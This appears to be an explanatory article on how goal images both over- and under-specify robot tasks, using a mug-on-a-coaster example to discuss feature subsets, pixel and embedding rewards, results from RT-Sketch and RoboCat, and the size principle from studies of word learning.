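# What a goal image leaves ambiguous, and how robots infer which features define the task

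## What does a goal image tell a robot, and what does it leave open?

A goal image is a picture of a finished task that a person gives to a robot as its instruction. To get a dinner table set, the person shows the robot a photograph of a set table, and the robot moves plates and forks until its camera view matches the photograph. The person doesn't have to write a program or describe the angle of each fork in words.

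Goal images are also easy to get from the data used to train robots. People have filmed robot arms doing tens of thousands of short tasks by remote control, and the last frame of each recording shows the finished task. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a robot on about 80,000 such recordings, using the final frame of each as the goal and teaching the robot to produce the actions that led up to it.

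*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) trained a robot model on recordings of both people and robots, and used goal images to steer it through tidying several objects on a tabletop. It also tested goal images taken from a person's own viewpoint, with human hands in the frame where the robot has grippers, and reports results consistent with the hypothesis that the meaning of a goal carries over from one body to another. The robot cannot reproduce those hands and has no reason to try, but the image alone does not mark them as irrelevant, so something in the system has to treat them that way.

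A user wants a clean mug on the coaster on the kitchen table, and nothing else, and photographs a mug there as the goal image. The photo also shows a lit lamp, a sugar bowl to the left of the mug, and evening light coming through the window. It over-specifies the task because it fixes a value for each of these details, though none of them affects whether the user will call the task done. The photo was taken from the side, so it also under-specifies the task by not showing whether there is a ring of old coffee at the bottom of the mug, which the user cares about a good deal.

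Researchers have complained that goal images show both too much and too little. Sundaresan and colleagues grant that an image could fully specify the intended goal, but object to the excess detail. *RoboCat* (2023), which presents a general-purpose robot-arm agent, raises the same problem, mentioning lighting and the positions of distractors, which are objects with no part in the task. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a standard test for household robots, warns that if an object is out of view in the goal image, many placements fit, and that an image is a poor way to ask for one thing inside another.

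### Policy, reward, feature, embedding

A robot's controller is called a policy, a function that takes what the robot observes and outputs its next action. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a second input, so one trained controller can serve many tasks. Given the mug photo, it should fetch the mug, and given a photo of a closed drawer, it should close the drawer. The policy is written π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s under goal g. The state is the condition of the whole scene at one moment, and a camera captures only part of it.

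Some robots learn such a policy by copying recorded actions. Others learn by trial and error to maximize a reward, which here is a score for how well a state meets the goal. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a goal as a compact code that represents the goal, paired with a function that measures how far the robot has achieved it. The robot can derive the code from the mug photo, but the photo doesn't specify the function.

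Someone has to add that function, and a common choice is a binary reward. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), the reward is 1 when d(φ(s), g) ≤ ε and 0 otherwise. Here φ(s) is a description of the state that keeps what is relevant to the goal g, d is the distance between the two, and ε is a tolerance. Nearly all of the difficulty is in choosing φ, because the same goal photo can define different tasks. If φ keeps the whole picture, the robot gets the reward only when the lamp is on, the bowl is on the left and it is evening, whereas a φ that keeps only the mug's position lets the robot get the reward even when the mug is filthy.

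Such a description may be a list of features or an embedding. A feature is one property of the scene, such as the mug's position or whether the lamp is on. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature as a function that turns observations into a number, such as the distance from the robot's hand to the table. A designer who writes a list of features can delete the lamp from it. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from an image or a sentence. The network learns these numbers jointly, and none of them has to correspond to a nameable property, so there may be no single number to delete for the lamp. Bobu and colleagues say that any such description should capture all the relevant aspects of a task and none of the irrelevant ones. Here, a feature is relevant if its value determines whether the user counts the task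 as done. Even before a network processes it, the mug photo leaves out some relevant features and includes irrelevant ones.

### Sixteen goals in one photo

Suppose a scene has n features, so that a state s is a list of n values and the goal image g shows one such list. Some subset S of the features matters to the user. The goal set, meaning all the states the user would accept as success, is then

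G_S = {s : s agrees with g on every feature in S}.

The photo does not show which features are in S. With n features, there are 2^n possible subsets, and the photographed state belongs to the goal set each one defines. These goal sets are all different as long as each feature can take at least two values.

In the mug example, the photo shows four features: where the mug stands, whether the lamp is on, which side the bowl is on, and the light outside. The user may care about any subset S of them, which gives 2^4 = 16 possible goal sets. If each feature has two possible values, the kitchen also has 16 possible states. A user who cares about none of the features (S is empty) accepts all 16 states, one who cares only about the mug's place accepts 8, and one who cares about all four accepts only the state in the photo.

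An exact copy of the photo would satisfy all sixteen of these users, but the robot cannot make it evening, and someone who asked for a mug may not want the lamp on at noon. The number of possible goal sets also doubles with each added feature, so ten features give 1,024 sets and thirty give more than a billion. A single photo cannot rule any of them out, though several varied photos can.

The same count applies to robots that learn from recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) considers an expert whose actions depend on an unknown subset of n state variables, which gives 2^n possible causal graphs.

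Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions over explicit symbols, has long used goals of this form. In *On-the-fly Macros* (2008), a goal is a partial state that assigns values to some of the variables, and any state that agrees with it on those variables is a goal state. In *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025) write a state as a set of atoms, elementary facts such as ON(a, b) for block a on block b, and a state reaches the goal when it contains all of the goal's atoms. In planning, whoever poses the problem writes down the list S, whereas a photo assigns a value to every variable without providing that list.

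Ståhlberg and Geffner's experiments give some idea of how useful it is to know which facts belong to the goal. They used hindsight relabelling, a training method that treats whatever a failed attempt achieved as if it had been the goal. One version took the entire final state as the achieved goal, another took only the facts from the original goal that the attempt had reached, and a third replaced the named objects in these partial goals with variables. The two versions that drew on the original goal learned general policies on large planning problems. Part of the benefit is that partial goals are easier to reach and provide practice tasks of increasing difficulty. But a robot can only create those tasks if it knows which facts belong to the goal.

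The sixteen goal sets don't include the user's real goal, because they leave out a fifth feature, the inside of the mug, which the photo doesn't show. The user might not care whether the inside is clean, might want it clean, or might want it dirty. Each of the sixteen goal sets therefore splits into three, which makes 48. Ruling out the ones that require a dirty mug takes common sense, because the photo contains no evidence against them.

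### Goals that no choice of features captures

The formula assumes that the user's wish amounts to fixing some features and freeing the rest. Plenty of ordinary wishes do not fit.

Suppose the robot's features are the coordinates of the mug and of the coaster, and someone has pushed the coaster a hand's width to the right since the goal image was taken. The user wants the mug on the coaster, wherever the coaster is, but no choice of S expresses that goal. If S contains only the mug's position, the robot must put the mug on a spot that is now bare table. If S contains both positions, the robot must first drag the coaster back. If S contains only the coaster's position, or neither, the mug can go anywhere.

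*DisCo RL* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2021) makes this point with a robot that packs items into a box, where the task depends on the items' positions relative to the box rather than their absolute positions. The method gives the policy a probability distribution over states instead of a single goal state, and uses the logarithm of a state's probability as the reward. With a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the reward is −½(s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ), where μ is the average goal state and Σ records how much each quantity may vary and which quantities vary together. Let m and c be the positions of a mug and a coaster along a table. If Σ lets both vary widely but only together, the reward is roughly −(m − c)²/2σ², where σ is the permitted gap, and it is highest wherever the two positions coincide. Subset goals are a special case in which the probability is spread evenly over the values of each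 ignored feature.

A simpler repair is to add a feature for the mug's position relative to the coaster. A subset of features then suffices again, as with an atom like ON(mug, coaster). Whether a goal counts as a subset therefore depends on a list of features that somebody drew up beforehand, perhaps without this user in mind. Ståhlberg and Geffner's version with variables extends the list further. A goal of block a on b and b on c becomes X on Y and Y on Z, for any different blocks. A user who would be happy with any mug in the cupboard has this kind of goal.

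A subset of features cannot express a goal with alternatives. If either of two coasters will do, a subset can require the mug to be on the photographed coaster or let it stand anywhere, but it cannot allow both coasters and rule out a third place. *Autotelic Agents* contrasts such goals with images. An image specifies a single target state, target coordinates specify a region of states, and a phrase such as "find a red object or a wooden one" combines separate regions. If goals need not be subsets of features, any collection of the kitchen's 16 states that includes the photographed one could be the goal. There are 2^15, or 32,768, such collections. Assuming that goals are subsets of features is a strong simplification that reduces the count to 16.

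A goal image also leaves tolerances open. Taken literally, G_S requires exact agreement, but a mug never lands in exactly the same place twice. The photo shows one position, while the user would accept a range of positions whose width depends on the object. Batra and colleagues observe that a book may go anywhere on a table while a flower must go into a narrow vase, and they recommend a separate threshold for each object. A reward with a single ε for everything is suitable only if the mug and the flower need the same precision.

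### Other ways to state the same goal

Batra and colleagues distinguish five ways to specify the goal of a rearrangement task. Each of them handles the mug differently.

| Form of goal | The mug task in that form | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Coordinates for the mug's final position | Misses if the coaster moves; omits cleanliness |
| Image | The photo | Fixes lamp, bowl and light; does not show the inside |
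| Language | "Put a clean mug on the coaster" | Leaves open which mug, and where on the coaster |
| Experience | The robot explores the kitchen while the clean mug is in place, and restores that state later | Takes in the lamp and bowl too |
| Predicates | on(mug, coaster), clean(mug) | Someone must define each predicate and tie it to what the robot senses |

Language works best here because the sentence names only the two things that matter. It works less well when layout matters. Sundaresan and colleagues give the example of a request to put the utensils, the napkin and the plate on the table. The request doesn't specify where the fork should go relative to the plate, and a user who wants precision ends up having to specify distances in centimetres. They propose a hand-drawn sketch of the desired scene, which shows the layout and lets the user leave out details that don't matter.

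*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that score how far along a robot is with its task, and finds much the same division of strengths as Batra and colleagues did six years earlier. Most of these models take the goal in words, which are easy to encode but can leave out physical detail as tasks grow longer. Goal images carry that detail but are sensitive to changes in viewpoint, object appearance, scene layout and the robot's own body. Goals written as predicates or code are precise, but they depend on direct access to the state of the scene, which simulators provide and real kitchens mostly don't. A robot with the goal clean(mug) still needs some way to look into the mug and decide whether it is clean.

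Batra and colleagues suggest that the experience form, unlike photos, could also let the robot spend time in scenes where the goal does not hold, so that it can tell important attributes from unimportant ones. For example, a kitchen with the lamp on and the mug in the sink could help it learn whether the lamp matters.

Under their scoring rule, an agent scores zero, however well it places the target objects, unless it passes a "do no harm" test, which in its simplest form checks that every other object is still roughly where it was at the start. The sugar bowl is irrelevant to the mug task, but the user would still be annoyed to find it moved, so it should stay where it was when the robot began work, regardless of where it appears in the photo. A robot that knew S would take only the mug's target from the photo and leave the rest of the kitchen as it found it, while a robot that matches the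 whole photo carries the bowl back to the left of the mug and fails the test. Staging the photo can also introduce such errors. In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026), a person performed the task by hand to produce the goal image, and the researchers suspect that objects accidentally nudged in the process distracted the robot.

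## What goes wrong when a robot matches the whole picture?

The simplest reward that a goal image can supply requires no decision about which features matter. The robot subtracts the goal image from its current camera image pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up. The reward is the negative of that sum:

r = −Σᵢ (xᵢ − gᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the current image and gᵢ its brightness in the goal image, both between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The reward is highest, at zero, when the two images are identical. In this case φ keeps the whole picture, and every pixel has the same weight whether it shows the mug or the wall.

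### When the light outweighs the mug

Suppose the camera takes greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, 4,096 in all, and the mug appears as a 5-by-5 square that is 0.8 brighter than the dark table. When the mug is in the wrong place, 25 pixels are too dark where it should be and 25 are too bright where it is. These 50 pixels each differ from the goal image by 0.8, so the squared distance between the two images is 50 × 0.8² = 32.

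If the mug is where it belongs but the whole image is 0.1 brighter than the goal image, each of the 4,096 pixels adds 0.01 to the squared distance, for a total of about 41. By this measure, an image that is a little too bright is further from the goal than one with the mug in the wrong place.

A higher-resolution camera doesn't help, because the mug and the background gain pixels in the same proportion. If the mug covers a fraction f of the picture and differs from the table by c, a brightness change of δ adds more error than a misplaced mug whenever δ > c√(2f). In the example, this threshold is about 0.09. A close-up in which the mug fills a tenth of the picture would raise it to 0.36.

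A difference in lighting can be harmless if the robot can't change it. If the kitchen stays brighter than the photo by the same amount whatever the robot does, the squared distance is 73 with the mug out of place and 41 with it in place, so moving the mug still reduces it by 32. But a difference the robot can change may keep it from doing the task. Suppose the lamp is on in the photo and off in the kitchen, and it brightens the whole image by 0.1. Turning on the lamp then reduces the squared distance by 41, and moving the mug reduces it by 32, so a robot with time for only one of them turns on the lamp.

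A binary reward with tolerance ε fails even if the robot never touches the lamp. With ε at 20, the robot can put the mug in exactly the right place on a brighter day and get no reward, because the change in light alone produces a distance of 41. Raising ε to 45 fixes that, but the robot then also gets the reward on an ordinary day with the mug in the wrong place, where the distance is 32. Any ε large enough to cover the first case also covers the second.

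Pixel distance is also a poor guide to where the mug should go. If the mug is k pixels to the side of its goal position, 10k pixels differ and the squared distance is 6.4k, up to k = 5. Beyond that the two squares no longer overlap, and the distance is 32 whether the mug is six pixels away or fifty. A robot that learns by trial and error therefore gets no reward for pushing the mug in the right direction until the mug is less than five pixels from its goal. The robot gets much more reward for matching the position of its own arm. An arm that covers 400 pixels and differs from the table by 0.5 adds 200 to the distance when it doesn't overlap its goal position, about as much as six misplaced mugs.

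### Autoencoders count pixels too

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, measured distance in an embedding rather than in pixels because two nearly identical arrangements of objects can look extremely different pixel by pixel.

The robot first moved at random and collected images, 10,000 for most tasks. A variational autoencoder was then trained on these images. It has two networks, an encoder that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the list. The training penalizes errors in the rebuilt pixels, and a second penalty keeps the lists close to a standard bell-curve distribution. This makes it easy to draw a new list at random as an "imagined" goal, so the robot can practise without anyone supplying photos. The reward is −‖e(s) − e(g)‖, the negative distance between the list for the current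 image, e(s), and the list for the goal, e(g). When a user later provides a real goal image, the encoder turns it into a list too.

In a simulated pushing task, the robot learned faster when its reward was based on embedding distance instead of pixel error, with everything else unchanged. On a real arm, the embedding-based method left the puck an average of 4.5 cm from its target over 15 runs, compared with 14.9 cm for an earlier method that took raw pixels as input and used pixel error as its reward.

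But an autoencoder is trained on an error summed over pixels, so the amount of the image each feature affects also influences what it stores, just as it distorted the pixel reward. Suppose the mug's position and the light both vary across the training images. A decoder that leaves out the mug gets 25 pixels wrong by 0.8, a squared error of 16. A decoder that ignores a brightness change of 0.1 across the image has a squared error of 41. If the embedding is too short to store everything, training favours the light, and small objects are among the first things left out. The light then also affects the embedding distance, though how much depends on how the encoder scales its numbers.

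Nair and colleagues varied the positions of the objects and, in one test, how many there were, but not the lighting or background. If the light never varies in training, the encoder doesn't need to store it, but an evening scene will then be unlike any image it was trained on. The researchers note that the encoder can give arbitrary results for situations it was never trained on, so they kept retraining it on new images.

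Many newer encoders never rebuild pixels. Some learn by predicting the embedding of the next video frame, and *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) explains why that can go wrong in a similar way. The background hardly changes from one frame to the next, so it is the easiest thing to predict, and the encoder can do well in training by storing little else. When Toso and colleagues examined three widely used image encoders on pictures of a simple maze, the direction in which the embeddings varied most mainly reflected background and layout. They propose extra training to remove such content, one of several attempts to build encoders that ignore it.

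Embedding distance can mislead even when nothing irrelevant to the task has changed. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) compares the embedding of a goal image with embeddings of pictures showing a ball at every permitted position in a maze. Near the goal, the distance was often informative. Further away, it could favour a spot that looked similar to the goal but lay on the other side of a wall. To get round the wall, the robot would have to pass through positions that looked less like the goal.

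### Sketches against photos

A policy that copies recorded actions has no distance to minimize, but it can still match too much of the picture. To test this, Sundaresan and colleagues used the same 80,000 or so recordings to train one policy that takes a goal image and another, RT-Sketch, that takes a line drawing of the finished scene. They compared both with RT-1, an existing policy that takes a written instruction.

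The researchers drew 500 sketches by hand, leaving out the robot's arm, and used them to adapt a network that turns photos into line drawings. They then ran the final frame of every recording through the network to get 80,000 sketches. They trained the sketch policy on these along with coloured sketches, edge-detected images and unaltered photos, while the image policy trained on photos alone. The two policies are otherwise identical, but some of the sketch policy's advantage may come from this more varied training.

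Sundaresan and colleagues tested a real robot at a counter with drawers, using 15 scenes for each of six skills. They had people mark the centre of the moved object in the final scene and in the goal image, and measured the gap in pixels. They chose this over scoring by image similarity, which they call brittle. They also counted runs with excessive retrying, in which the robot keeps picking up and putting down objects that are already roughly in place, sometimes knocking them off the counter.

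The table gives the results for moving one object near another, with and without clutter, and for a separate set of scenes with ambiguous instructions.

| Test (15 runs per policy) | Goal given as | Position error (pixels) | Excessive retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move near, no distractors | Image | 3.89 | 33% |
| | Sketch | 3.49 | 6% |
| | Language | 5.43 | 0% |
| Move near, 5 to 9 distractors | Image | 7.95 | 67% |
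| | Sketch | 4.78 | 13% |
| Ambiguous instructions | Sketch | 4.45 | 13% |
| | Language | 8.03 | 40% |

Without distractors, the image and sketch policies were about equally precise. Adding distractors doubled the image policy's error and raised the sketch policy's by about a third. The image policy often picked up the wrong object, in one case a blue drinks can instead of a blue bag of crisps. It retried excessively in 10 of 15 runs, compared with 2 of 15 for the sketch policy, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Volunteers who watched the videos also rated the sketch policy's results as closer to the goal.

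The image policy also retried more often than the sketch policy in all six skills tested without distractors, so clutter doesn't fully explain the retrying. Sundaresan and colleagues attribute it to the policy attending to pixel-level detail and trying to match the photo exactly.

Standing a can upright went wrong for a different reason. The image and sketch policies both tended to put the can in the right spot but leave it on its side. The image policy still had the lowest position error of the three, 4.18 pixels, because the position of a can's centre depends little on whether the can is upright. RT-1, which was given the words "place upright", stood the cans up but put them further from the target, with an error of 7.84 pixels.

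RT-1's errors on the ambiguous instructions mix ambiguity with unfamiliar wording. One kind of ambiguous instruction was "move apple near orange" with several oranges on the counter. Others, such as "move left apple near orange" or "complete the rainbow", used language absent from RT-1's training data. The table also has no language result for the cluttered scenes and no image result for the ambiguous ones, so no test compares all three kinds of goal under difficult conditions.

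The distractor test is small, covers a single skill, and uses sketches drawn by one person. In a separate check with 30 sketches by six other people, the sketch policy did about as well as with the originals. The researchers added the distractors after recording the goal image, so the photo showed a tidy counter while the robot faced a cluttered one. That mismatch is realistic for an older photo, but the test did not cover photos showing objects that have since been removed, or photos taken in different light.

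### Using the photo as an example

The usual way of training on goal images may encourage exact matching. The goal is the final frame of the same recording the policy is learning to copy, so the lighting, background and irrelevant objects are nearly always the same in the goal image and the scene. The policy gets little practice with goal images that differ from the scene in ways that don't matter.

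*RoboCat* instead treats the goal image as one example from the goal set, so the robot doesn't have to reach that exact state. In training, the goal for a successful recording is sometimes the final frame of a different successful recording of the same task. If the task is to put an apple in a bowl, both final frames show the apple in the bowl, but the bowl may be in a different place.

This requires someone to decide which recordings are successes at the same task. The RoboCat team used people's annotations to train success classifiers, models that predict from an image whether the task is done. The information about what matters therefore comes from outside the goal image. A failed recording can't be paired with another in this way, and the team used only its own final frame as the goal.

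In testing, every episode had a different goal image and a random starting arrangement. The agent stacked a red object on a blue one with a real arm in 80% of episodes and lifted a specified fruit in 54%. A policy can therefore work from photos that don't match the scene exactly, though these figures don't show how much the borrowed goal images contributed. The robots worked in standardized cages with similar backgrounds, and the paper lists robustness to different textures and more varied surroundings as future work.

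### Does the fault persist?

Experiments from 2026 still find it, most clearly for colour and clutter, and mostly in simulation.

Many of these failures involve planners that use a world model, a network that predicts how the embedding of the scene will change after an action. The planner tries many sequences of actions in the model and chooses one whose predicted result is close to the embedding of the goal image. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, tested three such planners on Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place on a flat canvas. LeWM and PLDM succeeded in 50.8% of runs with the usual colours and in 6% when the canvas changed colour, while DINO-WM fell from 20% to 10%. Changing the colour of the pusher cut LeWM to 12% and PLDM to 8% but barely affected DINO-WM. All three tolerated a few squares added to the picture, then got worse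 quickly as more were added.

The planners struggled even in the unaltered condition, although they had reached between 78% and 94% when tested close to their training data. Maes and colleagues blame images unlike those in training. Such images could cause failures even if the goal image matched the scene's new colour, so the drop cannot be attributed to a mismatch with the goal image alone.

Training on cluttered scenes does not reliably fix the problem. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) added moving distractors to three simulated tasks at eight levels of difficulty, and tested existing models at the same level they were trained on. Their success often did not recover, particularly at the higher levels, because they had trouble identifying which of several similar moving objects the task was about. The paper's own model, which receives a separate query describing the task,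 did about as well after training on clean scenes as after training on cluttered ones.

The evidence from real robots is more limited. *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* compares a goal-image policy with one that receives two clicks on the camera image and a label for the type of push. The policy with clicks did better at moving an object to a target (85% against 60%), pushing two objects together (70% against 60%) and separating one object from a cluster (65% against 30%), over 20 runs each.

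It is unclear whether clutter hurt the goal-image policy more than the policy with clicks. With five objects on the table, the goal-image policy's success at moving an object fell from 60% to 30%, while the click policy's fell from 85% to 50%. For pushing objects together, the goal-image policy fell from 60% to 40%, while the click policy stayed at 70%. Each cluttered setting had only 10 runs. The goal-image policy also had to infer the type of push from the photo, while the click policy was given the label.

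Policies that use no goal image have trouble with clutter too. *Ego Guidance* (2026) reports tests of π0.5, a policy that takes its instructions in words. Its success over two tasks fell from 90% to 35% when the researchers put a similar object beside the target, such as a carrot next to a cucumber. It fell to 45% with a checked tablecloth and to 60% with a flickering coloured light. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports that distractors that looked like the target had a limited effect on large general-purpose robot policies. Success collapsed when a distractor stood where the target usually stands, because the policies had learned to reach for that position. A drop in success in a cluttered scene is therefore weak evidence against goal images unless another kind of goal does better in the same scene, as the sketches did.

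Researchers keep using goal images because they help. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) cites work in which adding a goal image to an instruction led to substantially more successes, but warns that an unfaithful image misleads the policy from the first step. In this line of work, software usually makes the goal image by editing the robot's current view, so the lighting and the objects irrelevant to the task match the scene unless the editing changes them.

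That may be why the one favourable result on lighting comes from a method that uses edited goal images. *GIFT* (2026) shows a real robot picking up a bottle and placing one in a basket under lighting noticeably different from its training conditions. The paper presents these runs as image sequences without success rates. The runs also don't show what the policy would do if the goal photo were taken at noon and the robot used it in a kitchen at dusk, as could happen when someone reuses one photo all week.

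## What can be concluded from one example, and what from several?

One photo of the mug on its coaster fits sixteen goal sets, one for each subset of the four visible features. Suppose the user takes a second photo, again with everything the way they want it, but with the lamp off. The goal set has to contain both states, so it cannot require the lamp to be on. This rules out the lamp as a member of S and leaves eight candidates. A third such photo, with the bowl on the right and daylight in the window, leaves two. Either the user cares only about where the mug stands, or they care about none of the four features.

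More photos of this kind can't show that the user wants the mug on the coaster, because a user who doesn't care might also happen to leave it there three times. Successes can prove that a feature is irrelevant, if it changed and the user was still satisfied, but they can't prove that one is relevant. *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about words. A child who hears "fep" applied to one Labrador after another can never rule out that it means dogs in general.

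### The odds of a coincidence

A feature that stays the same in every photo is either relevant or constant by chance, and chance becomes a less likely explanation as the number of photos grows. If an irrelevant feature has two values, each equally likely in every photo, then each of the K − 1 photos after the first matches the first with probability ½. The feature therefore stays constant across all K photos with probability 2^−(K−1), which is 1/16 for five photos.

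But a kitchen has many irrelevant features. If ten of them vary independently in this way, the expected number that stay constant across five photos is 10/16 = 0.625, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48%.

| Photos | Irrelevant features expected to stay constant, out of 10 | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 5 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 94% |
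| 5 | 0.625 | 48% |
| 9 | 0.04 | 4% |

Real features are often in one state much more than the other, which makes them more likely to match in every photo by chance. If the lamp is on nine evenings out of ten, there is a 59% chance that it is in the same state in all five photos, and it takes 29 photos to bring that chance below 5%.

The calculation also assumes that every irrelevant feature could change independently from one photo to the next. Suppose the user stands at the counter and takes five photos in two minutes, moving the mug off the coaster and back each time. The lamp, the window and the wallpaper would be the same in all five whether or not they mattered, so for these features the five photos give no more evidence than one. A learner that treats the photos as independent will conclude that the lamp probably matters, and a hundred photos from the same evening would make it more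 confident. Robot data often has this problem. The RoboCat robots, for example, worked in cages with similar backgrounds.

### The size principle

Whether a constant feature counts as evidence depends on how the photos came about. Suppose each one shows a random draw from the goal set, so that every state the user would accept is equally likely to end up in front of the camera. Write |h| for the number of states in a candidate goal set h. If h is the true goal set, each of its states has probability 1/|h| of appearing in a given photo, and the probability of K independent photos is

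p(photos | h) = (1/|h|)^K

as long as all of them lie in h. If any photo lies outside h, the probability is zero. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this the size principle. Of two goal sets that both fit the photos, the smaller one makes them more probable, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of photos.

In the kitchen, the goal "mug on the coaster, lamp on" contains 4 of the 16 states, and the goal "mug on the coaster" contains 8. Five lamp-on photos have probability (1/4)^5 under the first goal and (1/8)^5 under the second, so they favour the first by a factor of 32. In general, K lamp-on photos favour "the lamp must be on" over "the lamp is irrelevant" by a factor of 2^K.

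The coincidence calculation gave a factor of 16 for five photos, rather than 32, because the first photo is not evidence about whether the lamp matters. It would be evidence for "the lamp must be on", which names a state in advance. But a learner who only suspects that the lamp matters must also allow for the possibility that it has to be off. If the two requirements seem equally likely, the first photo rules out one and doubles the weight of the other, so the suspicion as a whole is no stronger than before. Each later photo doubles the odds that the lamp matters.

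The probability that a feature matters also depends on the learner's prior, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this factor. If the prior odds are even, five lamp-on photos make it 94% likely that the lamp matters. If the prior is that only one feature in ten matters, the same photos make it 64% likely.

The argument fails if the photos are not random draws from the goal set. Suppose a robot tidies the kitchen five times without touching the lamp, which happens to be on, and the user approves the result each time. A user who wants the lamp on and a user who doesn't care would both approve all five. The approvals have probability 1 under both hypotheses, so they don't change the odds. Psychologists call this weak sampling, and they call random draws from the goal set strong sampling. Under weak sampling, the robot can learn whether the user cares about the lamp only by showing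 them a kitchen with the lamp off.

Even under strong sampling, the size principle must be combined with prior assumptions. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner considers every possible collection equally plausible, the best one always contains exactly the examples. Of the 32,768 collections of kitchen states that include the one in the first photo, the best after three different photos is the collection of those three states. A robot that adopted it would accept only kitchens it had already seen. If the robot instead assumes that goals are subsets of features, it can accept a kitchen it has never seen, such as one with the lamp off and the bowl on the left in daylight.

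The principle can also set the tolerances that a single photo leaves open. Suppose the mug's position varies by 2 cm across five photos. A permitted range of 4 cm makes those positions (2/4)^5, or 1/32, times as probable as a range of 2 cm does. If the positions had varied by 10 cm, the same extra 2 cm would make them (10/12)^5, or about 0.4, times as probable. The learner should therefore allow more room beyond the observed positions when they are more spread out.

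### Do people reason this way?

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the principle on 22 adults learning new words. Participants saw one or three photos labelled with a made-up word such as "fep", then picked out the other feps from 24 photos of animals, vegetables and vehicles. If one Dalmatian is called a fep, the word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. Two more Dalmatians fit all three meanings, but if the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three examples were Dalmatians.

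The results are averages over the three kinds of object, described here using dogs as the example. Participants extended the word to 76% of the other breeds after one Dalmatian, but to 16% after three Dalmatians. After three different breeds, they extended it to 91% of the other breeds. After three different animals, they extended it to 87% of the remaining animals, compared with 9% after one Dalmatian.

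Three- and four-year-olds showed the same narrowing. In one experiment, they chose other breeds 31% of the time after one example and 13% after three near-identical ones. In another, the experimenter named the single object three times, so both groups heard the word equally often, and the rates were 40% and 6%. The narrowing seems to depend on the number of objects, not on how often the children heard the word.

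Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, doubted that statistical inference explains why people narrow a word's meaning after several examples. They suspected that people do this because seeing similar objects side by side draws attention to shared details. When the examples were on screen together, participants chose 48% of the other breeds after one example and 11% after three. When the three examples appeared one at a time, for a second each, the effect reversed, and participants chose 31% after one and 53% after three. After six examples shown one at a time, they chose 52%, against 40% after one, a difference that could easily be chance. By the size principle, six examples should have narrowed the meaning more than three.

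Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 people each to find out which differences between the two studies mattered, and found that it was mainly the order of the trials. When people saw the single examples first, the narrowing was large, between 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations, whether the three examples appeared together or in sequence. When people saw the three examples first, the narrowing vanished or reversed. Lewis and Frank suggest that someone who has just seen three green peppers takes a lone green pepper for a fourth example of the same thing, and so chooses narrowly for the single example too.

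The order of the trials seems to have mattered in Spencer and colleagues' experiments, although they concluded that it made no difference. The gap between one example and three was 38 percentage points in their main experiment, but 8 and 4 points in the two experiments that put the three-example trials first, with the examples shown together. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, also found the narrowing with sequential examples, whether the three examples were identical or distinct. This suggests that people may count near-copies as separate evidence. A robot that didn't check for near-copies would likewise count five photos from one evening as five pieces of evidence.

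The evidence that people consider how the examples were chosen is weaker. In five further experiments, Lewis and Frank confirmed in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* that people generalize more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher supplies the example, but the effect was smaller than in the original study. In Fernbach's *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (2006), people judging which things share a property followed the size principle more often when the task made clear that the examples were drawn at random from the group with the property, though even then not consistently.

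Other results conflict with the Bayesian account. Jenkins and colleagues used the Bayesian model to predict that children who know more categories would narrow their generalizations more sharply after several near-identical examples, but these children generalized more broadly. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues later reported in *Learning words in space and time* (2021) that a model of how people perceive and remember the examples fits the data better than a Bayesian model that allows both strong and weak sampling. The results it captures include the reversal with sequential examples, which Lewis and Frank found only when the three-example trials came first.

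This doesn't affect the formula, which holds for any learner whose examples are random draws. But it matters for a robot that learns from people, because a user who gives it three similar photos as a hint expects it to make the same inference as Mr. Frog's helpers. Whether a user's photos are hints, and what the robot should infer from them if so, depends on how the user chose them.

### Features that travel together

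No number of successes can distinguish a relevant feature from one that always accompanies it. Suppose the user wants a clean mug but washes only the blue one, so every success photo shows a clean blue mug. If the robot's candidate goals are "clean", "blue" and "clean and blue", the first two are the same size and remain equally likely however many photos it sees. After K photos, the size principle favours "clean and blue" over either of them by a factor of 2^K, so the robot becomes steadily more certain of a goal that is too narrow. One success photo of a clean white mug would correct this. A failure photo of a dirty blue mug would not, because it rules out only "blue".

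Discarding the features that vary can also remove one that matters. If the coaster moves between photos and the mug moves with it, the robot will conclude that the mug can go anywhere, unless its features include the mug's position relative to the coaster.

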